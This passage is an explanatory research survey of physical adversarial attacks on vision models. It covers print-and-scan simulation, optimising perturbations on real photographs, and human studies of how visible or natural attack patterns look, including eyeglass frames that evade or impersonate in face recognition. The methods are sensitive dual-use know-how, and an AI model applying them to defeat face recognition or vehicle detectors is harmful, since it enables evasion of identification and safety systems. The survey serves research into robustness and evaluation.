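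The formula above applies the network only to the clean image, so the optimisation does not account for how the perturbation itself would print. Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues (2025), in *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images*, instead pass the altered image through a print-and-scan simulator as part of the random transformations. Their main target, a classifier that identifies which printer produced a document, is unusually hard to attack because printing the altered image puts the same printer's traces back into it. Random geometric and colour changes alone were not enough, but adding the simulator significantly raised the success rate.

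They also attacked a licence-plate detector with images they printed and photographed with a phone, and the simulator helped again. They did not test a plate mounted on a car.

### Using real photographs in the loss

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes an attack that needs no simulator. It prints the current altered images, photographs the sheet, cuts the images out and computes the loss on them. The difficulty is that nobody can differentiate through a printer and a camera, so the attack uses a shortcut called the straight-through estimator. If C stands for the whole chain from file to cropped photograph, then

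$$z=C(x+\delta),\qquad \nabla_\delta L\;\approx\;\nabla_z L(z,y)$$

The attack computes the loss on the real photograph z, but it applies the gradient at each pixel of z directly to the matching pixel of the file, as if the chain had left the image unchanged. It then clips the perturbation to the l_∞ budget.

The shortcut works well if the chain mainly fades or slightly blurs the image, because lightening a pixel in the file then lightens the same spot in the photograph. Misalignment is a bigger problem. If the gradient is a checkerboard of single pixels and the cropped photograph is one pixel off, every change lands where the model's gradient has the opposite sign, and the step lowers the loss instead of raising it. With stripes 30 pixels wide, the same error would reduce the effect by only about 7%. A smoothness penalty would therefore make such an attack less sensitive to imprecise framing,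 which a distance bound cannot do.

The printed test used six images and 113 photographs of printouts, taken with an iPhone 13 Pro. The classifier recognised five of the six clean images after printing. At ε = 4/255, it correctly classified three of the six under the ordinary iterated attack and none under the version with real photographs. Accuracy also fell to zero in many of the other settings with real photographs.

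Six images is a very small sample. The two versions gave different results at this budget for only three images, all in the same direction. Chance alone would produce such a one-sided split one time in four. The similar results at other budgets make chance less likely, but they come from the same images and equipment.

The photograph-based attacks did poorly on the original files because they were tuned to the printed versions. Usually the reverse happens, and an attack works as a file but fails in print. A researcher who printed only patterns that first succeeded digitally would have discarded these attacks.

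The same work also tested a patch in CARLA, a driving simulator. No colour inside the patch could change by more than 8 steps. The patch cut a detector's average precision from 43.29% to 4.22%. CARLA rendered these images, so the test involved no ink, paper or real lens.

### How far the small budgets reach

Singh and colleagues' finding that very small changes to a face helped digitally but not in print agrees with most of Kurakin and colleagues' results. For example, their least-likely-class attack had almost no effect in print at ε = 2 or 4. The exceptions are the one-step attack and the attack with real photographs. The one-step attack could succeed with any wrong label, whereas Singh and colleagues wanted the model to match a face to another person. The attack with real photographs used feedback on which changes survived the printer and camera.

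Few attackers would have that feedback. They would need the model's gradients, a printer they could use repeatedly and a camera much like the target's, held in nearly the same position each time. The six-image test used one printing and photographing set-up to make and test the perturbations, so it doesn't show how well they would work with another. Jan and colleagues report that their attacks transferred between devices, but their bound allows a larger difference from the original file.

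In 2025, Purnekar and colleagues added evidence that modelling the chain helps, using different equipment and targets. They did not repeat the six-image experiment, and their results do not confirm that 4 steps are enough.

Across these studies, there is also a trade-off between a tight distance bound and a wide range of viewpoints. The tightest bounds worked on flat sheets seen nearly head-on, where the attacker controlled the whole image. The road signs and solid objects worked from many directions, but their perturbations were penalized for size rather than capped, so they could grow whenever the attack needed a larger change. The CARLA patch comes closest to combining a hard cap with a realistic scene. The obvious next test is to print it and photograph it at several distances, next to a version with the same cap and a smoothness penalty. This would show whether smoothness still helps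 when the perturbation has to stay small.

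## What people notice

Researchers use l_p bounds to keep perturbations invisible. They use smoothness penalties mainly so that cameras can capture the patterns, and partly to make the patterns look less suspicious.

Three goals are easy to confuse. A pattern survives the camera if enough of it reaches the model. It goes unnoticed if people can't see the change or don't look at it. It looks ordinary if people see it and think nothing of it. A checked shirt is easy to see but looks ordinary, while a faint speckle on a road sign may go unnoticed but would look odd to anyone who spotted it.

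### A picture shifted by one pixel

Suppose the left half of a 224 by 224 pixel greyscale image is black and the right half is white. Moving the picture one pixel to the right turns one column of 224 pixels from white to black. The l_∞ norm of this change is 1, the largest possible, and its l_2 norm is √224, or about 15. Changing every pixel by 8/255 gives an l_2 norm of only about 7. The shift is almost 32 times an l_∞ limit of 8/255, yet hardly anyone would notice it without flipping between the two pictures.

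Total variation (TV) is also inconclusive. The finished picture has an anisotropic TV of 224 both before and after the shift, but the perturbation is a line one pixel wide with a TV of 448.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) uses shifting an image by one pixel as an example of a subtle change with a large norm. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) describes similar attacks, which search for a rotation angle and two shifts instead of new pixel values. Conversely, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a norm bound can admit noise that people easily see on a plain surface.

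### Close in norm but different to people

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) describes both mismatches as failures of necessity and sufficiency. Closeness in norm would be necessary for looking alike if every image that resembles the original were within the budget ε, and sufficient if every image within ε resembled the original.

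An altered image can look much like the original to people even when the l_p norm of the change is large, as with a slight shift or rotation. In two such examples with photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values changed, and the l_∞ norm of the change was at least 0.87. A defence trained only on perturbations within a small norm bound is not trained on images like these.

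To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online and ran separate studies for l_0, l_2 and l_∞. Each participant labelled 25 images by choosing among ten categories, without ever comparing two images. One group saw clean images, another saw adversarial images meant to fool only a model, and a third saw images with perturbations of a similar norm that were meant to fool people as well. If people label an image and its altered version differently, the two can't look alike.

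| Norm | Images | Size of the change | Correct labels, clean | Correct labels, meant to fool the model | Correct labels, meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_0 | handwritten digits | 4.5% to 4.9% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l_2 | small photographs | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l_∞ | small photographs | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the l_0 study, a researcher edited the digits by hand, aiming to fool both people and the model while changing as few pixels as possible. For the photographs, software raised or lowered the structural similarity to the original while keeping the norm within the same limit.

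The perturbation budgets for the photographs were large. An l_2 norm of 6 over 3,072 values is a typical change of 28 steps out of 255, and an l_∞ norm of 0.1 is about 25 steps, or about three times a budget of 8. Sharif and colleagues accept that lower thresholds might make it impossible to fool people, although they might also prevent some attacks on the model. The labels are also an imprecise measure of visibility. Someone can see noise all over a picture of a horse and still call it a horse, so the 97% in the table doesn't mean that the changes to those digits were invisible.

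### The smallest change that people see

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured visibility directly. Participants pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation step by step and stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. The analysis covers the 42 of 68 participants who passed all the attention checks. They judged ten kinds of perturbation on photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat.

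Two perturbations of the cat picture each changed 288 red values by equal amounts, so at equal strength they have the same l_p norm for every p. People noticed the change at a median of 62 steps when the altered pixels were scattered at random, but at 37 steps when they were around the cat's eyes, a difference that no l_p norm can account for. The l_3 norm fitted the whole data set best, though still with a lot of variation.

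On the panda picture, people noticed a change to a central square of 101 by 101 pixels at a median of 6 steps, but didn't notice a change to the whole picture until a median of 9.5 steps. Any l_p norm predicts that they would notice the larger area at least as early. Sen and colleagues suspect that the border of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal. This matters for patches because a TV penalty computed only inside a patch doesn't penalize the contrast between the patch and its surroundings.

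In the macaw results, people noticed the noise from a standard iterated attack at a typical change of about 2 steps, but noticed an equal-sized change to every value only at about 8.5. This doesn't show that smooth changes are harder to notice, because the second perturbation wasn't smooth in the sense of TV. It raised dark values and lowered light ones, so it faded the picture towards grey and followed the animal's outlines. As described earlier, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker found smooth perturbations easier to see than unrestricted ones, but only by their own inspection.

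Participants in this experiment could look back at the original picture at any time. A passer-by who sees a sticker on a sign has no original to compare it with, so the thresholds probably understate how much can go unnoticed on a street.

### Frames that should look like real glasses

For something worn in public, whether people find it ordinary matters more. In their 2019 eyeglass attack, Sharif and colleagues trained one network, the generator, to produce the frames and another, the discriminator, to distinguish them from 16,680 pictures based on real designs. The researchers had already moved the colours in these pictures into the printer's range. Each update to the generator combined a gradient for looking real, weighted 0.25, with one for fooling the face-recognition model, weighted 0.75.

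They then showed 301 people 15 real designs and 15 attack designs each, in random order, and asked which ones an algorithm had made:

| Frames | Judged real |
|---|---|
| Real designs | 61% |
| Generator, digital attack | 49% |
| Generator, printed attack | 45% |
| Earlier method, printed attack, with smoothness and colour penalties | 34% |
| Earlier method, digital attack, no penalties | 31% |
| Earlier method, digital attack, l_∞ cap of 0.47 | 30% |

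The cap didn't make the frames more convincing. It was very loose at 0.47 (about 120 steps), but this was the lowest value that kept the attack about as successful as before. With a cap of 0.12, digital impersonation succeeded in only 3% to 13% of attempts, depending on the model.

The smoothness and colour penalties may have helped by about 3 points, but the table can't isolate their effect. The penalised frames also had to work across many photographs of the wearer, which may have made them look stranger. A pattern with both penalties was still much less convincing than one from the generator.

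Real designs scored only 61% partly because software had transferred their colours and textures to a single frame shape. The participants also knew that some designs came from an algorithm and were looking for them. People on a street rarely look for such designs, and may take a pattern that looks computer-made for a fashion choice. Scores also varied widely between designs. Participants judged the most convincing 14% of the generator's printed designs real at least 60% of the time, as they did the better half of the real designs.

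In camera tests with three wearers and four models, wearers of the generator's eyeglass frames avoided recognition in 97% of video frames on average, compared with 67% for the earlier method. They impersonated someone else in 70%, compared with 31%. The impersonation figures probably favour the generator, because the researchers tried another target when its first one failed and appear to have tested the earlier method only on the final target.

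### Ratings of attacked cars

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, asked people how natural such patterns look on cars. They rendered 2,688 images in CARLA, covering five published attacks, clean cars and cars with ordinary painted designs. The 126 participants, mostly students in their early twenties, looked at each assigned image for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker followed their gaze, then rated it from 1 to 5. Every image received at least ten ratings.

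Clean cars had an average naturalness rating of 3.93, and the most natural-looking attack averaged 2.77. A clean car is a demanding baseline, since any unusual paintwork could lower the rating, but the gap is large given that some designers had presented their attacks as natural.

The viewing conditions affected ratings more than the picture on the car did. Ratings were higher from further away and in brighter light, and also varied with the viewing angle. Changing the conditions improved ratings by up to 34.73%, while basing the attack on a more fitting picture, in this case a cat, improved them by 5% to 8%. The background and the model under attack made no significant difference.

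These conditions also affected some attacks more than others. The UPC attack looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but less natural at 10 metres and from some angles. A researcher who shows participants only one viewpoint could therefore rank the two attacks in the wrong order.

People rated attacks as less natural when their gaze was more concentrated or stayed on the car more. This is only a correlation, and strange patterns may simply attract attention. One attack, DAS, was designed to avoid human attention, but people's gaze patterns for it did not differ clearly from those for the other attacks.

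Li and colleagues also surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks. Of the 20 that claimed their attacks were natural or stealthy, 11 ran no experiment to support the claim and only 5 tested it with people. However, the paper-by-paper table in *Supplementary Materials for Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, shows no test for 14 of the 20. It also lists the 2019 eyeglass work as making no such claim, although that work included a study with 301 people. The counts are therefore approximate, but on either figure most of the claims had no human evidence. The share of papers making such claims rose from 7 of 22 before 2020 to 13 of 26 afterwards.

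### Distances learned from human judgements

Structural similarity, an older measure that might replace l_p norms if they fit human vision badly, can rate a change of identity as smaller than added noise. Sharif and colleagues swapped one actor's face for another's in a portrait, and the two versions had a similarity score of 0.95. The original portrait and a noisy copy scored only 0.87, although both showed the same person.

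A newer proposal is to learn the distance from people's judgements. The best-known example, LPIPS, passes both images through a neural network trained to recognise objects and compares the network's internal values:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{N_\ell}\sum_{u}\big\|w_\ell\odot\big(\phi_\ell(x)_u-\phi_\ell(x')_u\big)\big\|_2^2$$

Here φ_ℓ(x)_u is the list of normalised values at position u in layer ℓ, and N_ℓ is the number of positions. The weights w_ℓ are fitted so that the distance matches many human choices about which of two distorted images looks closer to an original. Deeper layers respond to shapes and textures over larger areas, so a slight shift of the image should change this distance less than it changes a pixel norm. Li and colleagues cite work by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi as evidence that LPIPS matches human judgements of digital attacks well.

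This distance is the output of a neural network, so an optimiser can look for changes that people see but that barely affect the distance, or the reverse. Sen and colleagues measured distance in the last hidden layer of Inception v3. Among macaw pictures that people found just noticeably different, the median distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for an adversarial perturbation. This is an extreme case, because the perturbation targeted that same classifier and the distance had no weights fitted to human choices. A variant called E-LPIPS applies random transformations to the images before comparing them, much as EOT does for attacks, to make the distance harder to fool.

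On the car images, the rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.46 for structural similarity, 0.40 for E-LPIPS and 0.11 for LPIPS. On 504 real photographs, it was 0.36, −0.38 and −0.27 respectively. The correlations for the two learned distances, E-LPIPS and LPIPS, changed sign, so each was in the wrong direction on one set, whichever sign is correct. Li and colleagues suggest that adversarial patterns corrupt the values these measures rely on. The task may also be part of the reason, because the measures compare an image with a reference, while the participants rated how natural it looked without seeing the reference.

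Li and colleagues trained a network on the human ratings, and it reached 0.75 on new simulated images but only 0.43 on the photographs. An ordinary network trained on the same ratings reached 0.69 on the simulated images, so most of the improvement came from the ratings.

*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) used people's judgments of similarity instead of a formula. The search repeatedly generated small batches of altered images, and a person picked the ones closest to the original. About ten such choices were enough to find an image that the model got wrong. Different people made similar choices, which sometimes differed from a ranking by l_1 norm. But asking people is slow, and the study used small pictures of digits, objects and traffic signs.

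### Where a smoothness penalty helps

None of these studies showed people the same pattern at several TV weights, so they don't measure what smoothness does for appearance. A few typical patterns suggest what to expect:

| Pattern | TV | Survives the camera | People overlook it | Looks ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise on a sign | fairly low, because of its low contrast | often poorly | usually | no, if someone spots it |
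| Soft blotches of colour on eyeglass frames | low | well | no | often not |
| Fine black-and-white checks on a shirt | high | only close up | no | yes |
| Plain red eyeglass frames | near zero | well | no | yes |

TV mainly helps with one of the three goals, keeping the perturbation effective on camera. This can make the pattern easier for people to see, because the eye, like the camera, blurs fine detail at a distance but still picks up the broad shapes that TV favors.

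TV does not consistently match how ordinary a pattern looks. It penalises a checked shirt heavily and soft blotches lightly, although the shirt attracts less attention. It does remove pixel noise, which rarely occurs on manufactured objects. A very high weight leaves an almost plain surface that few people would question, but it also weakens the attack.
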